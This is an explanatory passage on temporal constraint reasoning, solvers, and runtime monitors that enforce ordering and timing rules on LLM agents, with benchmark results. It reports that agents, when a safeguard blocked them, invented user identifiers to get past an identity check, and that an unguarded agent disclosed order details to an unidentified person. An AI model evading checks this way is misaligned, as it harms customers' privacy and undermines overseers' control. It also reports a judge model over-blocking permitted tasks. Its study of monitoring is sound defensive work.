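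A negative cycle also shows which limits clash and by how much. In the spill, relaxing any one of the three limits by a minute would resolve the conflict. *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018) describes a check that returns either the earliest workable schedule or a negative cycle as proof of conflict, in time proportional to the number of events multiplied by the number of limits. In a hybrid system, the cycle is a much better error message than "infeasible" because it shows the model or the dispatcher which limits to question.

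### How much freedom a schedule leaves

Now suppose the crew can leave after 5 minutes instead of 9. The cycle adds up to $20 - 12 - 5 = 3$, so a schedule exists. To find every possible time for each event, Dechter and colleagues use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. It starts with a table of the stated weights and tests, for each event $k$, whether going through $k$ gives a shorter path from $i$ to $j$:

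$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min(d_{ij},\ d_{ik} + d_{kj}).$$

With $n$ events this takes $n^3$ updates, which is 27 for the spill, a million for 100 events and a billion for 1,000. If the distance from any event to itself comes out negative, the limits conflict. For the spill, the algorithm gives these distances:

| From | To alert | To departure | To arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Departure | −5 | 0 | 15 |
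| Arrival | −17 | −12 | 0 |

The first row gives the latest time for each event, and the first column gives the earliest once the signs are reversed. The crew can leave between minutes 5 and 8 and arrive between minutes 17 and 20. Nobody stated the 15-minute maximum for the drive, but it follows because the crew can't leave before minute 5 and must arrive by minute 20.

Any time inside an event's window is part of some complete schedule, so the dispatcher can set event times one by one without reaching a dead end, as long as code updates the other windows after each choice. According to *Dynamic Controllability of STNUs* (Hunsberger, 2013), each update takes time proportional to the number of events. If the crew leaves at minute 7, the arrival window narrows to minutes 19 to 20. If the crew is still in the station at minute 9, the cycle adds up to −1 again, and code can report the failure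 at once.

### When traffic decides the travel time

Suppose the drive takes between 12 and 18 minutes, depending on traffic. The limits are still consistent, because a crew that leaves at minute 5 and drives for 12 minutes arrives at minute 17. But if the drive takes 18 minutes, the crew arrives too late, at minute 23, and it can't leave any earlier. The check passes because it treats the driving time as something the dispatcher can choose, like the departure time. The problem is already visible in the table, where the limit for the drive is 15 minutes, less than the 18 it can take in traffic.

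Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, argued that controllability should replace consistency as the test when some durations are outside the system's control. A set of limits is consistent if some combination of times satisfies it. It is controllable if the system can set the times it controls so that the limits hold for every possible duration within the stated ranges. The spill plan is consistent but not controllable. To be sure of arriving by minute 20, a crew would have to leave by minute 2, or the dispatcher would need a crew at most 15 minutes away in the worst traffic.

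Controllability has three levels, which differ in how much the system has to know in advance. For example, a closer crew that leaves at minute 5 and drives for 12 to 15 minutes arrives between minutes 17 and 20. This plan is strongly controllable because the same timetable works in all traffic.

The dispatcher might also have to call the plant within 2 minutes after the crew arrives. No preset time works, because the call must come by minute 19 if the crew arrives as early as possible, but no sooner than minute 20 if it arrives as late as possible. The dispatcher can instead wait for the crew to report its arrival and then call. A plan is dynamically controllable if the system can meet all the time limits by reacting only to what has already happened.

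If someone instead has to shut a valve 2 to 3 minutes before the crew arrives, waiting doesn't help. If the crew will arrive at minute 17, the valve has to be shut by minute 15, but if they will arrive at minute 20, it has to stay open until at least minute 17. At minute 15 nobody knows which will happen. The plan is only weakly controllable, meaning a schedule exists for every possible drive, but the dispatcher would have to know the traffic in advance to pick the right one. If the last 3 minutes of the drive are predictable, a radio message from the crew 3 minutes before arrival would make the plan dynamically controllable.

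Dispatchers mostly need the dynamic kind, which was the hardest to analyse. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) found in *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty* that a computer can check it efficiently. Checking is harder if the plan has branches, such as evacuating a school only if the gas turns out to be chlorine. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) places the checking of such plans in a class of problems that most theorists believe to be even harder than the NP-complete ones.

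### Either/or limits

Every limit in a simple temporal network must hold at once, so the network can't represent the choices in an example from Dechter and colleagues. John travels to work either by car, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, which takes at least 60. Fred either drives himself, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, or carpools, which takes 40 to 50. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home.

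Choosing one option for each man gives four simple networks. Three are consistent. The fourth, with John on the bus and Fred sharing a car, contains a negative cycle, because Fred could not have arrived before 8:30.

Each check is quick, but every extra two-way choice doubles the number of checks. With 20 choices there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are more than a trillion. Deciding whether any combination works is NP-hard even when no limit has more than two options, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem. Many real problems are much easier because a good search can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

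Two crews that share a truck create a more general kind of choice. Either crew 1 returns the truck before crew 2 takes it, or crew 2 returns it before crew 1 takes it, and the two options involve different pairs of events. In *Backtracking algorithms for disjunctions of temporal constraints*, Koubarakis and Stergiou extended the framework to cover such choices. Their algorithms pick one option at a time and go back to an earlier choice when no remaining option fits the ones already picked.

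Some either/or limits can still be checked efficiently. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (2023) studies problems in which a single event may have several permitted windows, such as crossing a railway before minute 10 or after minute 15. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve these problems, and the tests included networks of up to 25,600 events.

For everything else, engineers normally use a general solver. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, combines a search over true-or-false choices with a checker for arithmetic. For the truck, the solver might assume that crew 1 goes first and test the inequalities that follow. If they conflict, it records the conflict so that it can skip every other combination that contains it. Google's CP-SAT uses related techniques and has built-in features for scheduling.

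When time runs out, a solver may return the best schedule found so far, or nothing. *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026) lists "unknown" among the possible outcomes, which a dispatcher must not treat as "impossible". In the software it describes, the time limit covers solving but not translating the problem beforehand, so a two-second limit doesn't guarantee an answer within two seconds.

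Legal deadlines set in calendar months are harder to test. Three months can last from 89 to 92 days, so no fixed weight is right when the starting date is unknown. *DateSAT* (2026) adds support for such problems and reports that SMT solvers previously had no explicit support for calendar dates.

### Language models that write the schedule or the program

*SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building tests of data-analysis agents, joins a language model directly to a simple temporal network. The model proposes a start time and duration for each event in a simulated company. Code then works through the events in order and calculates the window the limits still allow for each one. It keeps a proposed time that falls inside the window and moves any other to the nearest edge. In the spill, it would move a proposed departure at minute 10 to minute 8. If the limits are consistent, the result always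 respects them, which is probably enough for a simulation. For a real crew, minute 8 is the riskiest permitted choice, because it leaves no spare time for traffic.

Usually the model writes a program that specifies the limits, and a solver finds the times. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined what three reasoning models do before they write such programs. The problems included calendar scheduling and planning meetings in several places with travel between them. The models were told to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they did some of it in their reasoning.

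DeepSeek-V4-Flash used an average of 26,572 reasoning tokens per problem, including 6,123 on solving. At 50 tokens a second, that takes almost 9 minutes, including 2 minutes of solving that the program would usually repeat. Most of these problems are harder than the spill, but a crew with a 12-minute drive has to leave by minute 8.

The model's reasoning can also undermine the solver's guarantee, because a program may copy its answer from that reasoning instead of searching for one. About 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of their answer this way. Of these, 32 contained all or part of a wrong answer, and only one of the 32 gave a correct result. Of the 84 programs that did their own search after the model had reasoned wrongly, 32% were correct. When the reasoning is right, testing the final answer can't show whether a program copied it or searched for it.

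Amonkar and colleagues largely solved this by hiding names, times and durations behind placeholders. The program received the real values only when it ran. On the calendar and meeting problems, the tokens used for solving fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. Total reasoning fell by 31% for GPT-OSS-120B but rose by 54% for Qwen3.8-27B, which used more reasoning to prepare for the hidden values. Placeholders may have a larger benefit for time-critical work, because a program without values doesn't depend on a particular alert. Engineers could have it written and tested in advance and supply only the values during the emergency.

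Testing in advance matters because the programs are often wrong. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) separated mistakes in describing a problem from mistakes in coding it. On the four simpler factory problems, 91.7% of the combinations of model, workflow and problem produced a correct description in all three runs. But about half of the correct descriptions led to faulty code, and even the best workflow got both parts right only 67.7% of the time.

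A fixed translator could prevent many of these coding errors. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) takes this approach, with a small language for describing problems and a compiler that turns each description into CP-SAT's own scheduling constructs. The compiler can't correct a description that leaves out a limit.

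Models that write schedules without a solver vary even more. On the full set of 1,132 problems from Sharma and Sharma, GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule 55.9% of the time. Its success rate was at least 96% on factory timetables of every difficulty but only 4% on the hardest group of project schedules. With plain wording, its median valid schedule was 4.3% worse than the best known one, but the average was 747% worse because a few were extremely bad.

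### Correct calculations with wrong numbers

A solver's proof applies to the limits in its input, which may differ from the real ones. *Optimizing Earth Observation Satellite Schedules under Unknown Operational Constraints* (2026) studies a scheduler that has to learn the satellite's operating rules by asking about them. CP-SAT can prove that a schedule is the best possible under the rules learned so far, but the schedule may still break the real rules. One of the methods tested then drops the least important tasks until the schedule is allowed.

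When a language model writes the limits, checking the schedule against them would miss any mistake in the limits themselves. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) therefore tests each schedule against a separate reference version of the problem, which the researchers know is right. A dispatcher with a new emergency has no reference version, but a person can read a short list of limits before the solver uses it.

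The cycle totals show how much error the plan can tolerate. With a 5-minute preparation and a 12-minute drive, the total is 3, so the two estimates can be too low by a combined 3 minutes before the crew is late. Misreading the time of the alert by 10 minutes would exceed that margin. The controllability check also depends on its inputs, because someone has to supply the range of driving times. If the range is 12 to 15 minutes and one drive in fifty takes 25, a plan that fails on that drive will still pass the check.

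## Monitoring rules about time while an agent runs, and blocking violations

A planned schedule that meets every limit can still fail once work begins, because crews leave late and agents skip steps. A monitor detects these deviations by checking events against a specification as they occur. It can easily check ordering constraints, and also clock constraints if it receives regular clock readings. Responding to violations is harder than detecting them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) that software can stop an agent from taking steps in a forbidden order, though blocking can't make a crew arrive on time.

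### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic has two more basic operators besides $G$ ("at every moment") and $F$ ("now or at some later moment"). $X$ means "at the next step", and $a\ U\ b$ means that $b$ happens at some point and $a$ holds at every moment until then. With these, the rule "confirm identity before opening the record" becomes

$$(\neg\,\text{open})\ U\ \text{confirm}.$$

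This version is slightly too strict because it requires a confirmation even in a session where nobody opens a record. Adding "or nobody ever opens the record" fixes this.

A program can turn such a formula into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and may change state when an event arrives. The corrected rule needs three states: "not confirmed", "confirmed" and "broken". If the first relevant event is a confirmation, the machine moves to "confirmed" and stays there. If it is an attempt to open the record, the machine moves to "broken".

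ContrAgent supervises language-model agents with automata of this kind. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), who developed it, note in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the work per event doesn't grow with session length. ContrAgent's temporal operators count the agent's actions, so $X$ refers to the next action, whether that comes a second or an hour later.

The timed spill rule, $G(\text{alert} \rightarrow F_{[0,20]}\,\text{on site})$, belongs to metric temporal logic, and a monitor for it needs a timestamp for every event.

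### One rule followed through a log

Suppose a dispatch centre handles several sites, and every alert must be followed by an arrival within 20 minutes. The table shows how a monitor processes a short log.

| Time | Event | Open alerts in the monitor's memory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Alert 1 | Alert 1, due 14:20 | Undecided |
| 14:06 | Alert 2 | Alert 1, due 14:20; alert 2, due 14:26 | Undecided |
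| 14:17 | Crew arrives for alert 1 | Alert 2, due 14:26 | Undecided |
| 14:31 | Alert 3 | Not needed any more | Broken |

The centre broke the rule just after 14:26, but no event arrived at that moment. A monitor that runs only when an event arrives therefore reports the failure at 14:31, about five minutes late. If it also received a clock reading every few seconds, it would report the failure almost at once.

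Plain metric temporal logic can't match an arrival with its alert. The arrival at 14:17 would count for both of the first two alerts because it came within 20 minutes of each. Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables that can hold the alert numbers, so a rule can require an arrival for the same alert.

The time limits in that logic still have to be constants, which is a problem if the limit is 10 minutes for a chlorine leak and 40 for a diesel leak. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a monitor for a simulated vehicle, with time limits that depend on the data in each request. The software calculates the deadline when the request is made and stores it with the event, so the monitor only has to compare two times. The due times in the table work the same way.

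### When a verdict is final

The verdict in the table could never have been "satisfied", because even if every crew had arrived in time, a later alert might have gone unanswered. But no later event can undo a violation, so that verdict is final.

Without the time limit, a monitor can't confirm a violation either, because the arrival might still come. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no monitor can reach a final verdict on such a rule while more events may follow.

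They also prove a condition that an engineer can check by counting. It applies to formulas written with "until" and negation, which are enough to express the other operators here. $F\,a$ is the same as $\text{true}\ U\ a$, and $G\,a$ is the same as $\neg F \neg a$. The spill rule becomes

$$\neg\big(\text{true}\ U\ (\text{alert} \wedge \neg(\text{true}\ U_{[0,20]}\ \text{on site}))\big).$$

The engineer counts the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. If every count is odd, a monitor can detect every violation. If every count is even, it can detect every case in which the rule is permanently satisfied. In the spill rule, only the outer "until" lacks a limit, and it has one negation around it, so a monitor can detect every violation. Removing the 20-minute limit adds a second unlimited "until" with two negations around it. Because one count is now odd and the other even, this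 test no longer guarantees either kind of detection.

ContrAgent can settle untimed rules because sessions with an agent end. It distinguishes rules that are permanently satisfied or broken from rules that are satisfied or broken only for now. For example, if a confirmation must follow every refund, the rule is broken for now after each refund until the agent sends the confirmation. If the session ends first, the rule is permanently broken. This works for a customer-service chat, but a dispatcher can't wait until the end of the shift to learn that a crew never arrived.

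### How much a monitor has to store

Checking an ordering constraint takes very little memory. For rules about the past, *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) reports that an operator without a time limit needs constant storage, while a timed operator must store a set of time intervals whose size varies.

The monitor in the log stores one due time for each open alert, so its memory depends on how many alerts can arrive within 20 minutes. More complicated rules may need every event in the window. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) describes a simple method that records them all in a table, with one column per event. One row holds the timestamps, and the others record whether each part of the rule held at that event. If at most $k$ events can occur per unit of time and the rule looks $w$ units ahead, the table needs up to

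$$k \cdot w + 1$$

columns. With at most 3 events a minute and a 20-minute window, that is 61 columns. A gas sensor that reports ten times a second would need 12,001 for the same window, and doubling either the window or the event rate would roughly double the table.

This is still a small amount of data for a modern computer. Memory becomes a concern when the windows last for days, events arrive very quickly, or the monitor tracks thousands of customers separately.

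Some rules need much less memory than the general method uses. If one arrival could answer all open alerts, the monitor would only have to store the oldest unanswered one, because its deadline comes first.

### Margins and early warnings

With signal temporal logic, a monitor can report whether a rule is met and by what margin. Suppose the gas concentration at a school must stay below 10 parts per million for 20 minutes after the alert. If the highest reading in that time is 7, the margin is 3, and if it is 12, the margin is −2. When a condition must hold at every moment in a window, the margin is the smallest one in that window, and when it must hold at some moment, the margin is the largest.

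The margin can fall from 6 to 3 to 1 while the rule still holds, which gives operators time to act. However, the margin is normally measured in the units of the quantity being monitored rather than in time. If a crew must come within 100 metres of the site within 20 minutes, two crews that both reach the exact spot have a margin of 100 metres, even if one arrives at minute 5 and the other at minute 19.

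For the spill, the consistency check from the previous section gives a better warning, because it uses the crew's minimum driving time.

When no fixed minimum is available, software can use earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule. ProbGuard, described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), does this by modelling how the agent moves between states. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. Only one study supports this figure, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

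In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests that language models could help by predicting likely future events. He argues that formal methods should still build the monitors and enforce the rules. He also warns that querying a language model may take too long for a monitor with a strict time limit.

### Blocking an action and causing one

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to either let each action through or stop the run. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) shows that this works only for prefix-closed rules, meaning that if a log satisfies the rule, so does every shorter log made by cutting off the end.

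The rule "never open a record before confirming identity" is prefix-closed, but "every alert gets an arrival" is not. A log with an alert followed by an arrival obeys the second rule, but the same log cut off just before the arrival does not. Stopping the run at that point would guarantee that the alert is never answered.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that can suppress an event, delay it, or insert one just in time if the system hasn't produced it. Delaying events helps enforce minimum waits, such as keeping a valve shut for at least two minutes, and inserting them helps meet deadlines. Hublet, Lima and colleagues built EnfGuard, which accepts rules in metric first-order temporal logic and can issue commands at any time, without waiting for the system to act first (*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, 2025).

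But an enforcer's capabilities determine which policies it can enforce, as Hublet, Basin and Krstić write in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. Software can send a message or delete a file before a deadline, but it can't make a fire crew arrive at a chemical plant. A dispatch system can at most enforce a rule about its own actions, such as when to call a second crew, which makes a timely arrival more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

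The enforcer also has only partial control over a language-model agent. When a rule requires a particular action next, ContrAgent tells the agent which action to take and rejects any other it proposes. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of unfinished duties under rules without a time limit. If the agent still fails to act, ContrAgent records a violation.

### How Agent-C refuses a call

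Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C checks every tool call an agent proposes before the call runs. Tool calls are an agent's requests to look something up or change something. Agent-C's rules have forms such as "before A, the agent must have done B" and "after A, the agent must do B".

In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number. The rule requires the agent to look up the customer by email and find an account that owns the order before reading the order. Under a different safeguard, the agent fetched the order immediately and revealed its details to an unidentified person.

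Agent-C keeps a trace, which is a list of all calls so far with their inputs, their outputs and relevant facts from the database. When the model proposes reading the order, Agent-C provisionally adds this call to the trace. It then translates the trace $\tau$ and the specification $\Psi$ into logical formulas and asks the solver Z3 whether

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible continuation of the trace would obey the specification. In this case there is none, because no later call can place a customer look-up in the past. Agent-C therefore refuses the call.

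The same query is more lenient about actions required later. If every opened file must eventually be closed, the agent may open one, because it could still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state. Its proof of correctness covers only sessions that end normally, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent performs the required call.

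After a refusal, the model has to produce a different call. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can discard the text back to the start of the call and regenerate it, making the same mistake less likely. With commercial models, it has to resend the whole prompt because the providers don't supply the token probabilities it needs. In tests on retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, going back only to the start of the call reduced the discarded text from 257 tokens per step to 18. When the retries run out, Agent-C adds an error message that the model can read at its next step.

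Agent-C's rules concern the order of events rather than clock time, and an event's "time" is its position in the trace. A developer could probably still enforce some time limits. If the booking system reported the hours since a purchase, a rule could forbid cancellations after 24 hours. But a rule about a later call can't refer to facts from the database, so this method couldn't express "arrive within 20 minutes of the alert".

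### Agent-C compared with AgentSpec and a judge model

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a simpler rule system in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider.

In tests with a simulated household robot, hand-written rules kept the robot from completing any hazardous tasks. Without the rules, it completed 79% of the hazardous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

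DynaGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters that checks whether the agent is following a policy written in English rather than as formal rules.

Kamath and colleagues compared all three on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B when the simulated customers had no harmful intent. "Kept" is the share of runs that followed the policy, and "done" is the share that followed it and completed the task.

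| Safeguard | Retail, kept | Retail, done | Airline, kept | Airline, done | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

Kamath and colleagues scored conformance against the same rules that Agent-C enforces, so the 100% result shows only that the software works as designed. It would not reveal a rule that someone had forgotten or mistranslated from the policy.

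The gain in completed tasks also depends partly on how completion is defined. A task counts as failed if the agent solves the customer's problem but breaks a rule on the way, so the agent without a safeguard could not have scored above 37.7% on retail tasks. Even so, Agent-C more than doubled the share of retail tasks completed within the rules, which is what a company would want. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks.

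Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. On retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of runs without a safeguard. Agent-C raised its task completion rate from 76.5% to 80.5%, and GPT-5's from 71.0% to 73.6%. Agent-C made a larger difference when the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. In 17 such retail scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less correction.

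The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language. They report that AgentSpec failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. But its conditions can be ordinary Python functions that receive the history of the run, so a developer could probably have written the missing checks by hand. Such a function could also read a clock, but it would run only when a trigger occurred, so it would need a regular clock event to detect that an expected action had not happened.

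The result for the judge model is consistent with another test, but the cause is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on permitted and forbidden customer-service tasks in seven fields.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
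| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The judge blocked forbidden tasks as reliably as ContrAgent did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. Putting the rules in the prompt worked well when there were few, but with ten or more rules, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

These scores come from the benchmark's own labels, so they are more independent than Agent-C's conformance score. However, Xiao and colleagues built their rules from the benchmark's procedures, and two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. Neither comparison shows how well a strong current model would perform as a judge. The benchmarks also favour symbolic checks because their policies are explicit. A judge model is more useful when a rule depends on meaning, such as whether a reply is misleading.

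### What happens after a refusal

Blocking forbidden actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open-weight models on the same family of customer-service tasks used to test Agent-C. The safeguard blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. When the safeguard blocked the direct route, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the identity check.

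Agent-C's much better results may come from helping the model find a permitted call instead of just blocking the forbidden one. Its rules can also check an identifier against the database, which would expose an invented one. But the two studies used different models, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the 5% finding as very low, again because it rests on a single study.

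Refusals also take time. With Agent-C, the average harmless task took 480 seconds instead of 333, or 44% longer. The checks may account for only part of this. Wang and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds for each of AgentSpec's checks, yet AgentSpec added 76 seconds per task in the tests by Kamath and colleagues. The model probably spent most of that time retrying after refusals or continuing tasks it would otherwise have ended early. Supervision can add much less time, as with ContrAgent, whose median delay was 0.135 seconds, about 7% of the usual run time.

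Average check times are a poor guide for time-critical work because a single slow check can cause a missed deadline. Kamath and colleagues allowed the solver up to two minutes per query. That is acceptable for a refund, but it is a quarter of the time available to a spill crew that has to leave by minute 8. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a valid continuation, so a query that ran out of time would apparently count as a refusal. Refusing by default is safe when the call would reveal someone's order history, but dangerous if it holds back the only crew that can still arrive in time.

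## Answering before the deadline

Code can reject a model's bad answer, or run a fallback action when no answer arrives in time, but it can't make the model answer sooner. If the spill crew has to leave by minute 8, a model that takes 9 minutes to choose a crew misses the deadline.

To meet a deadline, developers can use a faster model, train a model to reason less when time is short, run a fast model alongside a slow one, or do the slow reasoning in advance. Most of these methods don't need a symbolic module. Code helps most when a decision is simple enough to calculate, because then the system doesn't have to wait for the model.

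### A fast model and a slow model in parallel

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* tests models in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue while the model thinks. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a partner who acts independently. Each game advances one step each time the model generates a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

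The steps last from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 3 to 25 minutes at the speed the researchers measured, about 21 tokens a second. "Real time" here therefore means minutes per step, which is closer to a dispatcher's pace than a driver's.

The researchers compared two kinds of agent, both built on DeepSeek models. The reactive agent picks a move at every step without long reasoning. The planner reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves. Their own system, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The slow model reasons continuously about the situation as it was when the reasoning began. Towards the end of each step, the fast model reads the current situation and what the slow model has written so far, then chooses a move.

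The table gives average scores across the games, where 1 is the best score observed. The first two columns of scores are for medium difficulty and the last two for steps of 8,000 tokens.

| Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 4,000 tokens per step | Easy games | Hard games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Planner | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| AgileThinker | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

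In one Snake game, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planner detected the trap, but its plan was based on an old position, and the snake hit a wall. AgileThinker avoided both mistakes because its fast model could read the warning in the slow model's unfinished reasoning.

AgileThinker beat both single agents in all three games even when its two models had to take turns and share the same number of tokens, so its advantage doesn't come only from extra computing power. It also beat them in all three games when each step lasted six minutes on a real clock.

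The results were more mixed with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games. At 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent alone beat AgileThinker in two of the three games. At 32,000, the planner alone beat AgileThinker in Snake. Developers also have to decide how many tokens of each step to give the reactive agent. The best amount was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

Cutting a slow model's reasoning short is simpler, but when the researchers forced DeepSeek-R1 to answer within 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01 because it usually produced no valid move. Telling a model to stop isn't reliable either. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that interrupted models may continue reasoning inside the answer, which delays the reply.

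### Training under time pressure

AgileThinker's designer fixes the split between thinking and acting beforehand, although the best split changes from moment to moment. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, published in November 2026, instead trains a single model to decide when to stop reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger.

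The training method combines three techniques. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so the model loses reward if it takes too long. New observations enter the model's context during reasoning, so it can revise its choice before it acts. The time pressure also rises gradually. Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step and shortens the step after every 40 rounds. The step reaches 50 tokens by round 640, so each cut shortens it by about a fifth.

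The table shows how much each technique added in Snake, as a share of the maximum reward. Each row includes the techniques from the rows above. The unfamiliar task was a version of Snake that the model had not seen in training.

| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens per step | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | Unfamiliar, 200 | Unfamiliar, 100 | Unfamiliar, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
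| + game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually shorter steps | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Letting the game run during training made the largest difference. Seeing new observations during reasoning helped mainly at the slowest speed, and the gradual schedule helped most at 100 tokens per step. Adding the techniques in a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to help.

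On unfamiliar tasks in both games, the fully trained model earned 83% of the reward on average, compared with 18% for AgileThinker. It used no second model or other added module. The same model, trained under time pressure but with a fixed cap on reasoning before each move, earned 61%. These results suggest that most of the gap comes from practice under time pressure and the rest from choosing when to think.

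The comparison puts AgileThinker at a disadvantage, though. Its slow model had trained only in games that pause while the model thinks, and the steps lasted 50 to 400 tokens, at most a tenth of the shortest step in the Gym. The researchers did not test AgileThinker with models trained under time pressure. Their results show that training can replace the two-model arrangement for a small model in very fast games, but not whether it can do so for large models with several minutes to answer.

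The trained model also isn't guaranteed to answer in time. On the unfamiliar Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, it won 69% of games, lost 12% through a bad move and lost 19% because it hadn't moved in time. The model trained in games that pause until the model moves lost every game by acting too late. A dispatcher would still need a timer and a fallback action outside the model. The training also requires an environment that developers can slow down, so a spill team would have to train its model in a simulator.

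### Newer models against a real clock

More capable models don't solve the problem by themselves. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 50 tasks in games and simulated websites, such as winning an auction before bidding closes. With a real clock, the best success rate was 44%.

They then compared six of the models under different clocks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the environment paused while the model reasoned, but only 14% when the environment kept running. Some of that drop could come from slow servers, so they also ran a version in which every 64 tokens took one simulated second, whatever the server's actual speed. Claude Opus 5 still completed only 30%.

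More reasoning helped all six models when the environment paused. When generating tokens used up time, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests assistants in simulated phone apps, also reports that performance on time-sensitive tasks can fall as models reason more. Developers therefore can't assume the lowest or highest reasoning setting is best.

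Some models missed deadlines even after noting them in their reasoning. In a board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but then rechecked coordinates for 12.5 seconds. An AI judge attributed 41% of all failed attempts under the real clock to poor handling of time, including reasoning for too long, missing a change and acting at the wrong moment. The other 59% had causes such as faulty clicks and incomplete attempts, which might also occur with a faster model.

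### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

A slow model can also prepare instructions for a fast one to follow. TypeSafe AI's Jev is one such fast model. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains that Jev answers set questions about a situation, for example by choosing from a list of options, and never generates text.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol on their own benchmark, RealtimeBench, which is separate from the similarly named benchmark by Tang and colleagues. RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds on average to respond, and Jev took about half a second. When the games were paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol averaged about 44 points and Jev 28. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol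 fell to 1.51 and Jev to 13.51.

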